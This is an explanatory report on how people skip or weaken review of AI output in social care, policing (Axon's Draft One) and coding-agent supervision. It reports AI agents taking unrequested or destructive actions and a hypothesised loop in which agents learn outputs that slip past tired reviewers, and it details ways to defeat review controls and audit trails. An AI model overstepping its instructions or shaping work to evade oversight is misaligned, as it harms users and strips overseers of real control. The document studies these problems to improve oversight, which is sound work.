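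If the saving is only 20 seconds, a careful check can easily use it up. The clinician has three quicker options: ignore the draft (as most did at Stanford), send it after a glance, or tell the AI to fix it. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied the last option in *Editing with AI*, in which nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. Giving the AI instructions took the doctors less effort than editing the text themselves, but it was less precise and introduced errors. To be safe, a doctor who asks for a new version has to reread the whole reply, and probably few would do that to check one changed sentence.

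### Social workers who check for an hour and social workers who skim

The best evidence of an actual workaround comes from interviews in social care, because interviews can show what people do on purpose. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, published *Scribe and Prejudice* in February 2026. It covers AI tools that record a social worker's conversation and turn it into a case note or an assessment. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the charity CARE, says that 85 local authorities use such tools in social care.

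In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar transcript, Oliver Bruff describes how he and the institute's other researchers worked with 17 councils in England and Scotland in 2025. They carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with senior managers and technical experts. Some social workers said they had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others said they saved two or three minutes here and there.

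The tools are supposed to hold back every document until the social worker signs it off. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company concerned with social care, the institute found that some social workers spent an hour carefully checking the AI's output, while others, under extreme time pressure, skimmed it in minutes and pasted it into the council's case system.

A social worker who knows that the procedure calls for a proper review but skims because there is no time is using a workaround. The social worker has looked at the text, so this isn't quite a pro forma check, but the sign-off is the same as after an hour's work. The interviews don't establish how common this is. They also don't show that an hour is always better, since some of it may go on rewriting the AI's stiff, formal language.

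Some staff who skim the tool's output may not think they are cutting corners. According to CASCAIDr's summary, some social workers and managers saw "loads and loads of risks" in the tools, while others thought the main risk was forgetting to press record. Someone who thinks of the tool as a dictaphone would think a quick look is enough. They are like the nurses who worked around policies they had never heard of. The remedy would start with telling them what the tool gets wrong.

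Social workers described errors by AI tools, some of them serious, including invented suicidal thoughts, mistakes with accents and dialects, and jokes and remarks about pets that ended up in children's files. CARE reports that false warnings about suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records, so at least some of them must have got past the person who signed. The record doesn't show whether that person skimmed the document or read it and missed the error.

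Councils have done little to find out how social workers use AI tools in practice. They mostly evaluated the tools by hours saved, assessments completed and the length of waiting lists. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute's description of current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch". Measuring hours saved also favours teams that check less. A team whose members each spend an hour checking will report a much smaller saving than a team that skims, just as a nurse who logged an honest override looked worse than a colleague who used a copied wristband.

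Dumfries and Galloway council in Scotland has a stricter rule. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, told the webinar that staff must edit every note before they copy it into the case system. Managers then check that records are personal to the child and don't look as though an AI wrote them. Morgan also said the council wasn't using the time saved to give social workers more cases, which removes one source of pressure to skim.

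The editing rule at least makes people open the document. But a social worker who has read a correct note in full still has to change something, and one who hasn't read it can comply by changing a word. Over time, an edit could become no better evidence of review than a ticked box. The managers' check has a similar weakness if it concentrates on style, because a false statement can be written in warm and personal language. An edit history wouldn't reveal whether staff in Dumfries and Galloway were evading the rule, though none of this shows that they are.

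Under the council's procedure, staff are supposed to copy the text into the case record, so finished text with no draft behind it doesn't necessarily mean that somebody used a workaround to avoid the audit trail. Unless the council keeps the AI's draft and links it to the record, later readers will have trouble seeing what the social worker changed, even if everybody followed the rules.

### When staff turn to a tool nobody approved

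Some people who give up on an approved tool turn to shadow AI, meaning unapproved tools such as a chatbot on a private phone. Using one to get through the day's notes is a workaround even if they check the output thoroughly, because it bypasses the official tool.

Stored drafts can't be used to count these cases. If a clinician at Stanford ignored the draft in the portal and pasted in a reply from a private chatbot, the data would show only a discarded draft followed by a reply in the clinician's name. The messages in the Dartmouth study date from 2020 to 2024. If any clinicians were already using chatbots by the end of that period, some of the replies used as examples of human writing may have been written with their help.

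Usage figures are just as ambiguous. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff to use its transcription tool and has about 300 regular users. Morgan let staff choose whether to use it because some were sceptical and others needed time to gain confidence, and that may explain the whole difference. But the figure would be the same if a few dozen of the others were using a different tool. Researchers can ask staff directly in surveys, but they rely on people admitting to something their employer hasn't allowed, and most of the staff interviewed in the Dutch hospital denied sharing logins.

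Staff may give up on an approved tool for several reasons. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that their AI scribe lacked information about the patient and missed key details. Social workers found that transcription tools handled some accents poorly. When a portal drafts three paragraphs and the doctor wants two sentences, the doctor has to shorten the draft, which a general chatbot will do on request. Whether people who give up on a tool write by hand or use a chatbot on their phones probably depends on how much time they have.

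Restrictions on the approved tool can add to the temptation to use an unapproved one. Some of the councils in the Ada Lovelace study don't allow AI transcription for statutory assessments, decisions about a person's mental capacity or safeguarding (protecting people from abuse and neglect). Some police forces don't allow it in meetings they attend. There are good reasons for these limits, but the social worker still has to write the document and may have got used to starting from a draft. After a ban, they could end up using the tool with the fewest controls for the most sensitive writing.

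In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, the approved AI scribe kept the recording and transcript for 30 days and tracked how much of its text the doctor accepted. It also automatically checked the draft for statements that the conversation didn't support, and corrected or removed them before the doctor saw it. When a doctor uses a private chatbot instead, the deployer has none of these records or checks, and doesn't know which model wrote the text or what the doctor typed in. The patient's details may also go to a company that has no agreement with the hospital.

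The missing record matters most when somebody discovers a fault. If an approved AI scribe turns out to confuse two drugs, the hospital can list every note the scribe drafted and have people check them. It can't do this for a popular chatbot with the same fault, because it has no record of which notes staff wrote with the chatbot, and those notes look like any others.

Shadow AI can also make the approved tool look better than it is. Suppose 100 doctors use a scribe. Eighty of them change 10% of the words in a typical note, and the other 20, who are very unhappy with it, change 60%. The average is 20%. If those 20 doctors move to a private chatbot, the average the hospital sees falls to 10%, although the scribe is no better and those doctors' notes now have no edit history.

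## What happens when software forces police officers to review AI drafts?

Dumfries and Galloway council trusts its staff to follow its rule that they edit AI notes, but American police forces can have software enforce a similar rule. Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. Axon expected some officers to approve drafts without reading them and built in controls to prevent this.

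Prosecutors use police reports to decide whether to charge someone, and officers reread them before testifying about events from months or years ago. The reports also take a long time to write. Police Magazine reported that when Axon launched Draft One, the company estimated that officers can spend up to 15 hours a week on what is essentially data entry. *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Stanley, 2026) describes Draft One as apparently the dominant product of its kind.

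Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, explains how officers write reports with the software. The officer picks one or more recordings, which the software has already transcribed, and enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest. The officer can add details by typing or talking. Draft One then writes a draft of about 200 to 800 words, which the officer revises. At agencies that use Axon's records software, the officer submits the finished report to a supervisor there. At other agencies, the officer copies the text into another company's system.

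### Getting a false statement past five controls

The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes an error from tests at Carnegie Mellon University. The AI's input stated that nobody had taken an assault victim to a medical facility but gave no reason. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. The researchers tested three kinds of generative AI, so Draft One might not make this exact mistake, but officers need to catch errors like it.

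When the recording lacks a detail that the report needs, Draft One leaves a gap marked "INSERT" in square brackets. Officers get an error message if they try to submit the report with a gap still in it. Filling a gap properly means remembering or looking up a fact, so this control comes closest to requiring a check. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that officers can quickly delete the brackets instead. The software also marks only the gaps it detects. In the assault report, the AI had filled the gap with an invented reason, so there would be no bracket for the officer to notice.

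An agency can also have Draft One add absurd sentences to its drafts, which the officer must remove before submitting or copying the text. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. Looking for these sentences at least makes the officer skim the draft, and they might notice a real error. However, spotting them requires no knowledge of the incident, so someone who had never been to the scene could delete them and leave in the sentence about the victim refusing to go to hospital.

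Real AI errors are occasionally just as silly. In December 2025, a police report in Heber City, Utah, said an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," a sergeant said, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists memo notes that this error was harmless because it was easy to detect, but that a different film might have caused a far more dangerous one. A crime drama, for instance, might have added a gun that nobody at the scene had.

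Another optional control requires the officer to change a minimum share of the words, which the agency can set at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. The agency also decides whether the software blocks a report that falls short or only displays a warning. Axon's software doesn't count deleting a bracket or an absurd sentence towards the minimum, but it does count deleting other words or moving words around without changing them.

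At the 10% setting, an officer has to change 40 words of a 400-word draft. Correcting the statement that the victim refused to go to hospital takes about four. If that was the only error, an officer who reads the whole draft and fixes it still has to change about 36 more words. Officers can also reach the minimum without reading the draft by moving a paragraph, which could even put events in the wrong order.

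Agencies can also block Draft One for certain kinds of incident. By default, it is unavailable for felonies, the most serious class of crime in American law, and for any incident with an arrest, though an agency can change both settings. EFF found that Palm Beach County's sheriff allows it only for incidents without a criminal charge. This may be the most useful of the five controls because it limits the harm when an officer misses an error. However, it doesn't make officers check any facts, and it depends on them labelling the incident honestly.

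Finally, the officer must type their name under a statement before submitting the report or copying the full draft. In the default wording, the officer confirms that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it accurately represents their recollection, and are willing to testify to its accuracy if needed. This is the only control that requires the officer to vouch for the report's accuracy. It could make an officer more careful, since a defence lawyer can bring up a false certification at trial. But as with any attestation, the software can't verify that the officer has reviewed anything.

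The statement also relies on the officer's memory, which the draft may already have influenced. An officer who doesn't remember why the victim stayed at the scene might read that the victim refused to leave, find this plausible and sign. A related concern in the Federation of American Scientists memo is that drafting from camera footage gives officers no chance to record their own experience before they see the AI's version. Nurses had a similar problem when they heard a colleague name the drug before they checked the bottle.

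Draft One makes a proper check easier by showing the recording and its transcript beside the draft. But when an agency creates a new user role, Axon's default settings let people in that role read transcripts and generate drafts, but not play recordings. Comparing the draft with the transcript won't reveal words that the transcript got wrong.

### Copying half a draft without signing

Officers whose agencies use another company's records system can copy part of a draft before they sign. Axon lets them highlight and copy up to 250 characters at a time, until they have copied half the draft. A draft of 2,500 characters is roughly 400 words long, so an officer could copy about 200 words in five steps without seeing the statement.

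An officer may do this for an honest reason, such as wanting to keep one good paragraph from a poor draft and write the rest by hand. But that paragraph could be the one in which the victim refuses to go to hospital, and the officer would not have certified any review of it in Draft One.

In this case, the log records the officer's request for a draft but no signature. The entries would be the same if the officer had rejected the draft and written the whole report alone. Counting only signed drafts would therefore miss some reports that contain AI text, while counting every request would include some that contain none.

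### What the log shows when an officer changes the incident type

Each time an officer asks for a draft, Draft One logs the officer's name, the recordings used, the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest. Axon, which sells Draft One, points out that agencies can use this log to find officers who were blocked because of the incident type and then changed the type to get a draft. Relabelling a case so that the tool accepts it was one of the workarounds predicted from hospital practice.

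Suppose an officer enters a felony, can't get a draft, and asks again two minutes later with the charge changed to a misdemeanour, a less serious crime. The first entry might have been a slip, so a supervisor would have to compare both entries with the charge in the filed report. An officer who knows what the agency blocks can enter a permitted label the first time. The log then shows one ordinary request, and a reviewer can detect the false label only by comparing it with the report.

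Someone also has to look at the log. Axon's instructions for finding these entries across many users have 12 steps, including opening the exported file in Excel and filtering it. The log is in a different place for agencies that use Axon's own records software.

The log can sometimes show that an officer didn't check the draft, because the time between the request and the signature is the most the officer can have spent on it. If the two are a minute apart, the officer can't have compared a long draft with a half-hour recording. A gap of an hour doesn't show that the officer checked the draft, since they may have been doing something else.

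### What EFF found in 2025

In spring 2025, EFF sent public records requests to dozens of agencies that it believed were using Draft One. In July, it published its findings and a review of Axon's manuals and marketing. Its main finding was that Draft One didn't keep the original draft or any later version. The draft disappeared when an officer copied the text into another system and closed the window.

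In a recorded discussion quoted by EFF, an Axon product manager said that the software didn't store the AI's original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and attorneys' offices. As a result, nobody could tell from the record which parts of a report the AI had written. If an officer's testimony contradicted the report, the officer could blame the AI, and that would be hard to disprove.

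Some agencies couldn't list the reports that officers had written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that these reports were "not searchable". The Palm Beach County sheriff's office found more than 3,000 from about four months because staff could search for the line disclosing the use of Draft One, which officers there had to include. In Frederick, Colorado, a police sergeant said the department could identify the reports while the automatic disclosure was on, but not after it turned the disclosure off.

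Axon had more information than its customers because it tracked which reports used Draft One. When police in Frederick asked for help with a journalist's request, an Axon representative first told them that "this wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy", but the company then exported the list for them. That reply suggests a low priority more than a plan to hide the reports, but the decision not to keep drafts was clearly intentional.

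Axon also told the Frederick police about a bug that had let officers get past the controls on at least three occasions. Because the software hadn't kept the drafts, anyone investigating those reports would have had trouble telling whether the officers had corrected the AI's text or filed it unchanged.

*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025) includes Axon's full reply to Ars Technica. Axon said that Draft One follows normal police practice, in which only the final, approved report is saved and lawyers don't get the changes made along the way. It also said that the audit trail had recorded every use of Draft One from the start, that reports include a disclaimer by default, and that agencies could now export figures on how many drafts each user had generated and submitted.

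The new figures address part of EFF's criticism, since EFF had found no way to see how a whole agency used Draft One. The comparison with normal practice is less convincing, because an officer writing alone gives their own account in every draft, while Draft One generates the first version itself. An investigator needs that version to find out what the officer corrected or failed to correct.

Axon also claimed in its statement that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. But the software can't enforce review, and its minimum-change rule is optional. Even an agency that uses the rule can choose a warning that officers are free to ignore.

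### What agencies can keep now

Axon planned to add a setting in December 2025 that lets American agencies keep original drafts. It is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. Draft One still doesn't save the edited versions, but an agency that turns the setting on can compare the AI's draft with the final report. In the assault case, an investigator could see that the AI wrote the sentence saying the victim had refused to go to hospital, and that the officer didn't change it.

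But the original draft won't always show where a false statement came from. Officers can type or dictate extra details for Draft One to work into the text before it writes anything. The log records that an officer added details, but the system doesn't store what they were. If the officer had mentioned a refusal there, the AI would only have repeated it, and the saved draft would look the same.

California's SB 524 became law on October 10, 2025 (LegiScan's *CA SB524*, 2025; text in AGORA's *California SB 524*). An official police report written partly or wholly with AI must now include a disclosure that names the program. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and what footage it drew on.

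A California agency therefore can't rely on Axon's default setting. Another setting deletes a saved draft once the agency has deleted all the recordings it was based on. If the agency keeps reports longer than recordings, it could lose drafts that the law requires it to keep. Axon advises agencies in that position to leave automatic deletion off.

The law doesn't require agencies to keep edited versions. Under the enacted text, the audit trail need only identify the user and the footage, although the Federation of American Scientists memo describes the law as requiring an audit trail of later changes. A court can compare the first draft with the final report, but may not be able to tell when the officer made a change or whether a supervisor asked for it.

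The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 7, 2025, requires police reports written with generative AI to include a disclaimer. The author must also certify that they read the report and reviewed it for accuracy. Agencies must have an AI policy but don't have to keep drafts. The law therefore adds a duty to certify the review but no evidence that would show whether it happened.

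A second Utah bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have made agencies publish whether they require forced edits, inserted errors and limits on crime types, and whether employees can switch these controls off. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but the House struck its enacting clause on March 6, 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026), and it didn't become law. The 2026 version of the rule in Counsel Stack's *Use of generative artificial intelligence by law enforcement* (2025) lists no changes since 2025.

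### How many agencies turn the controls on

There seem to be no public figures for how many agencies use the optional controls. Westword reported that in Colorado, police in Arvada and Westminster turned off the absurd sentences, while those in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used them. A white paper by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that the company was getting "not-great feedback" on this feature. According to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), journalist Tekendra Parmar found that agencies had turned off tools that show which reports AI wrote. These examples show that some agencies remove controls, but not that most do.

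A police chief might turn off the squirrel sentences because they add work to every report, including those by officers who already read carefully. A program that promises to save time is also harder to defend if officers spend some of that time deleting them. Independent evidence that Draft One saves time is already lacking. An ACLU article on research by the criminologist Ian Adams and others mentions a 2024 study that found no time savings.

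Figures on how much officers change the drafts are also missing, although Axon can measure this. Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) describes how an AI model compares the draft with the submitted report and summarises the officer's corrections, deletions and additions. The comparison is meant to make the drafts more accurate. Axon could also use it to report how often officers change nothing, but the document contains no results.

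A newer study described in the ACLU article looked at the quality of the reports instead. In it, 92 senior officers, who had spent an average of 22 years approving police reports, rated 80 reports, including 20 drafted with Draft One. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Accuracy was one of five qualities they rated, and the statistical evidence for the difference was only moderately strong (*p* = 0.038). The officers also judged how accurate the reports seemed, without comparing them with what happened.

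The officers did no better than chance at telling which reports AI had helped to write. A supervisor is supposed to be a second reader, but may not know to check a report for AI errors if it has no disclosure line, and officers can delete that line before they submit the report. The log still records the use of Draft One, but the supervisor would have to look there.

### When a careful officer looks careless

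Draft One's controls measure effort because the software can count it, for example by finding unfilled brackets or adding up changed words. The software can't verify whether the victim refused to go to hospital, because it has only the transcript and whatever information the officer provided. If it could reliably recognise the false sentence, it could have left it out of the draft.

The effort officers put into a draft may not show whether they caught its errors. The Carnegie Mellon researchers tested this more directly by asking experienced police officers to correct reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, this was a university exercise and nobody had trained the officers to edit AI text,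 so police with the right training might do better. But these officers' only task was to correct the text, and they still left serious errors in it.

Word counts are just as unreliable in the other direction, because an important correction can be very short. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) examined how computer security analysts used AI drafts for 108 reports. In 59 of them, the analysts kept at least 95% of the draft. In 20 reports, they changed only the recommendation and kept a median of 97.9% of the text. Most of these 20 reports would have failed a 10% minimum for edits, even though the analysts may have thought hard about the most important part, the recommendation that tells the reader what to do.

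Other people leave drafts unedited because they have stopped thinking about them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), participants looked for faults in generative AI and could have another AI write up what they found. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without edits. One said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". A minimum-change rule would have made this person type more without giving them a reason to think about the fault they were reporting.

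Forced edits can also spoil saved drafts as evidence of whether officers reviewed them. If the software doesn't require edits, anyone who compares the drafts with the final reports can see that an officer filed 50 in a row unchanged, and a supervisor can ask why. If the software requires officers to change at least 10% of each draft, the same officer can move a paragraph in each one, and all 50 reports will look edited.

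## Do people who supervise AI agents stop checking too?

An AI-drafted police report has no effect until the officer submits it, but an AI agent's actions take effect while it works. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent may take hundreds of steps, including reading files, editing code, installing a package and running commands. One of those commands could delete a database, and the finished code might show no sign of it.

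Many agents stop before a risky step and ask the person for permission. They also produce a trace, a record of their plan, actions and stated reasons. When an agent writes code, a programmer is supposed to review it before merging it into the project. People can avoid careful checking by approving every prompt, switching the prompts off, reading only the summary at the end of the trace, or merging the code after a glance.

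### Approving every prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

An experiment in the same article is more worrying. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

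Programmers might be more careful with their own projects, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The fall over time may also be partly an artefact, if the testers who answered the most prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

Programmers' own accounts also suggest that people check less, though less strongly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 20.6% approving them by default, and 33.6% becoming less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

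Careful reading doesn't always help, because an approval prompt may show a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no sign that people pay more attention to prompts when they see fewer of them. In its experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who were asked about every action let through 40% of those seven. Another group first set their own rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask me", so they saw about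 11 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt about as much in control as the first group.

Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might want $12 insurance they hadn't thought to request. Yan also recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the rest, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Switching the prompts off

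Users can also tell Claude Code to stop asking for permission. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Other users write rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules cover far more than they seem to. A rule that allows any Python command permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

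Whether bypassing the prompts is a workaround depends on the deployer. A company may allow its programmers to do so inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can do little harm. If the company relies on someone approving each command, the same setting defeats the check. Even then, bypassing the prompts leaves a more accurate record than approving 300 of them unread as a formality. As long as the log records the mode, a reviewer can see that the checks were skipped.

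In 80 of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had set the agent to approve the actions involved automatically. But nobody knows how many sessions with automatic approval ran without trouble, so these reports can't be used to calculate how often it leads to harm.

When people don't approve each of an agent's actions, software can still check them. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second AI model examines risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic began making this mode the default for many customers in August 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These figures don't apply to ordinary sessions, and the difference may partly reflect people using the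 two modes for different work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every approval prompt carefully. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

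### What people miss in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's trace. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and displays its plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. They got a wrong result in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the saving from annual aquarium passes. In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price for six participants and used an estimate. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. In the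 failed pizza order, the trace recorded that the agent had added three items. The participant read this and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests. Participants now judged finished answers. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the list. They also took longest with the list, averaging nearly nine minutes per answer. The researchers used different tasks for each display, which may explain some of these differences.

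People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart of the agent's steps encourages people to judge the answer this way. It shows, for example, that the agent visited a museum's website and compared prices, but not that it read the wrong price.

For the last study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace in a new display and linked each item to its evidence. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one.

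The published averages imply that this small gain came from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new display, since they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. They found errors faster with the new display, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271, but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. With only 12 people, the changes in speed and confidence are uncertain. A display like this could still make a deployer's figures look better, because reviews are quicker and reviewers more confident, even if just as many errors get through.

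Participants had about five minutes for each answer, and several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday use. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes stopped reading the agent's reasoning early or skipped it because of time, fatigue or too much information.

### Merging code after a glance

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project through a pull request, which others can review before somebody merges it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents for popular open-source projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, and most of the rest were reviewed only by AI.

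Agents' pull requests seem to get human review about as often as people's do, which suggests that oversight hasn't collapsed. In projects that had pull requests from both, 29% of the agents' requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of people's. A human reviewer took part in about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of people's.

The human comments did differ. About a quarter of those on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% of those on people's requests. As with signed medical notes, the data can't show how carefully anyone read the code.

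Other studies of pull requests even suggest that AI code gets more discussion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from humans, although they were merged slightly faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code had more faults.

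### Could careless approval shape future agents?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that weak oversight could make itself worse through training. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals become an even less reliable guide to whether the agent did the right thing.

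Data support the first part of this argument. The testers approved more dangerous commands after many prompts, and participants in the trace studies accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. The paper also cites research in which users preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them more.

The rest is conjecture, and the paper calls the loop "potential". It cites evidence that developers use human ratings in training and users' behaviour in evaluation, but it doesn't show that anyone trains agents on permission clicks, or that an agent became easier to approve as a result. It also notes that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models. The paper describes this as a further loss of human correction, but such training would also give careless human approvals less influence.

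To test the missing steps, researchers could train one copy of an agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then see whether new reviewers miss more errors in the second agent's work. Anthropic already addresses a related problem by hiding the agent's explanations from its automatic checker, so that the checker doesn't approve a bad action because the explanation is persuasive. People who read the trace still see those explanations.

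### Checking less or checking differently

People who approve fewer steps may have found a better way to supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from a study Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. According to the summary in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed.

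Some of the rise may come from users who always wanted more automation but took a while to change Claude Code's settings, which at the time required approval by default, as Anthropic acknowledges in the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and those who distrusted the agent may have left long before their 750th session. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would give them more to interrupt.

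Users do seem to save their attention for some decisions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. A plan is also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line.

But interrupting an agent catches different problems from approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A programmer who notices an agent rewriting the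 wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. But if the agent deletes a database or sends an email, the harm may be done before anyone can react.

The survey also shows little sign that developers make up for approving actions less carefully. Those who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, but they didn't use more safeguards. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These are self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't show whether anyone's oversight weakened with experience.

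To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users before and after they switch to automatic approval, on similar tasks, and count the harmful actions that take effect. If users have only changed how they check, they should stop about as many harmful actions as before, interrupt soon after the agent goes wrong, and keep approval prompts for actions they can't undo. If they have stopped checking, more harmful actions will take effect, even if users interrupt more often. Researchers would also need to plant some harmless mistakes, because interruption counts leave out errors that nobody noticed. They would have to record which actions an automatic checker blocked, or they could wrongly credit the user with stopping them.

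## How does one person's workaround become a department's routine?

A nurse who tapes a copy of a wristband barcode to a cart has made a shortcut for everyone who uses that cart. The next nurse can scan the copy without knowing why it is there. Workarounds can also spread by word of mouth, as when a doctor who signs AI drafts unread tells a colleague that the drafts are usually fine. Most of the people who start or copy workarounds seem to be trying to do their jobs well.

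### Why conscientious people start

In *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) examined how nurses feel about working around the electronic systems that hospitals use to order and record medicines. A researcher spent all or part of 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian teaching hospitals and compared what nurses did with a map of the official procedure. The team also held 46 interviews and seven focus groups. Of the 113 participants, 106 were nurses, and the other seven helped to introduce or support the systems. The fieldwork seems to date from about 2010, so the software has probably changed a lot since.

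Most nurses thought that workarounds broke the rules and could endanger patients and their own careers, but they also thought they couldn't be good nurses if they followed every rule. To them, being a good nurse meant being quick, safe, attentive to each patient and helpful to colleagues. One nurse said that if two nurses went to the bedside for every intravenous medicine, patients would die waiting for their drugs. That is probably an exaggeration, but this nurse was choosing which checks to keep, and said that a second person always went along for the more dangerous medicines.

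Wanting to look competent could also lead to a workaround. At one hospital, the software put a clock beside a patient's name when a medicine was overdue, and anyone could look up which nurse was responsible. Nurses said the clock made them feel that they had failed or that others would think them lazy. Some cleared it by marking the medicine as "delayed", which didn't get the medicine to the patient any sooner. At the other hospital, the alert appeared only inside the patient's chart. Nurses there shared their patients as a team, and they mostly treated the alert as a reminder. Because the hospitals differed in both display and teamwork, we can't tell which mattered more.

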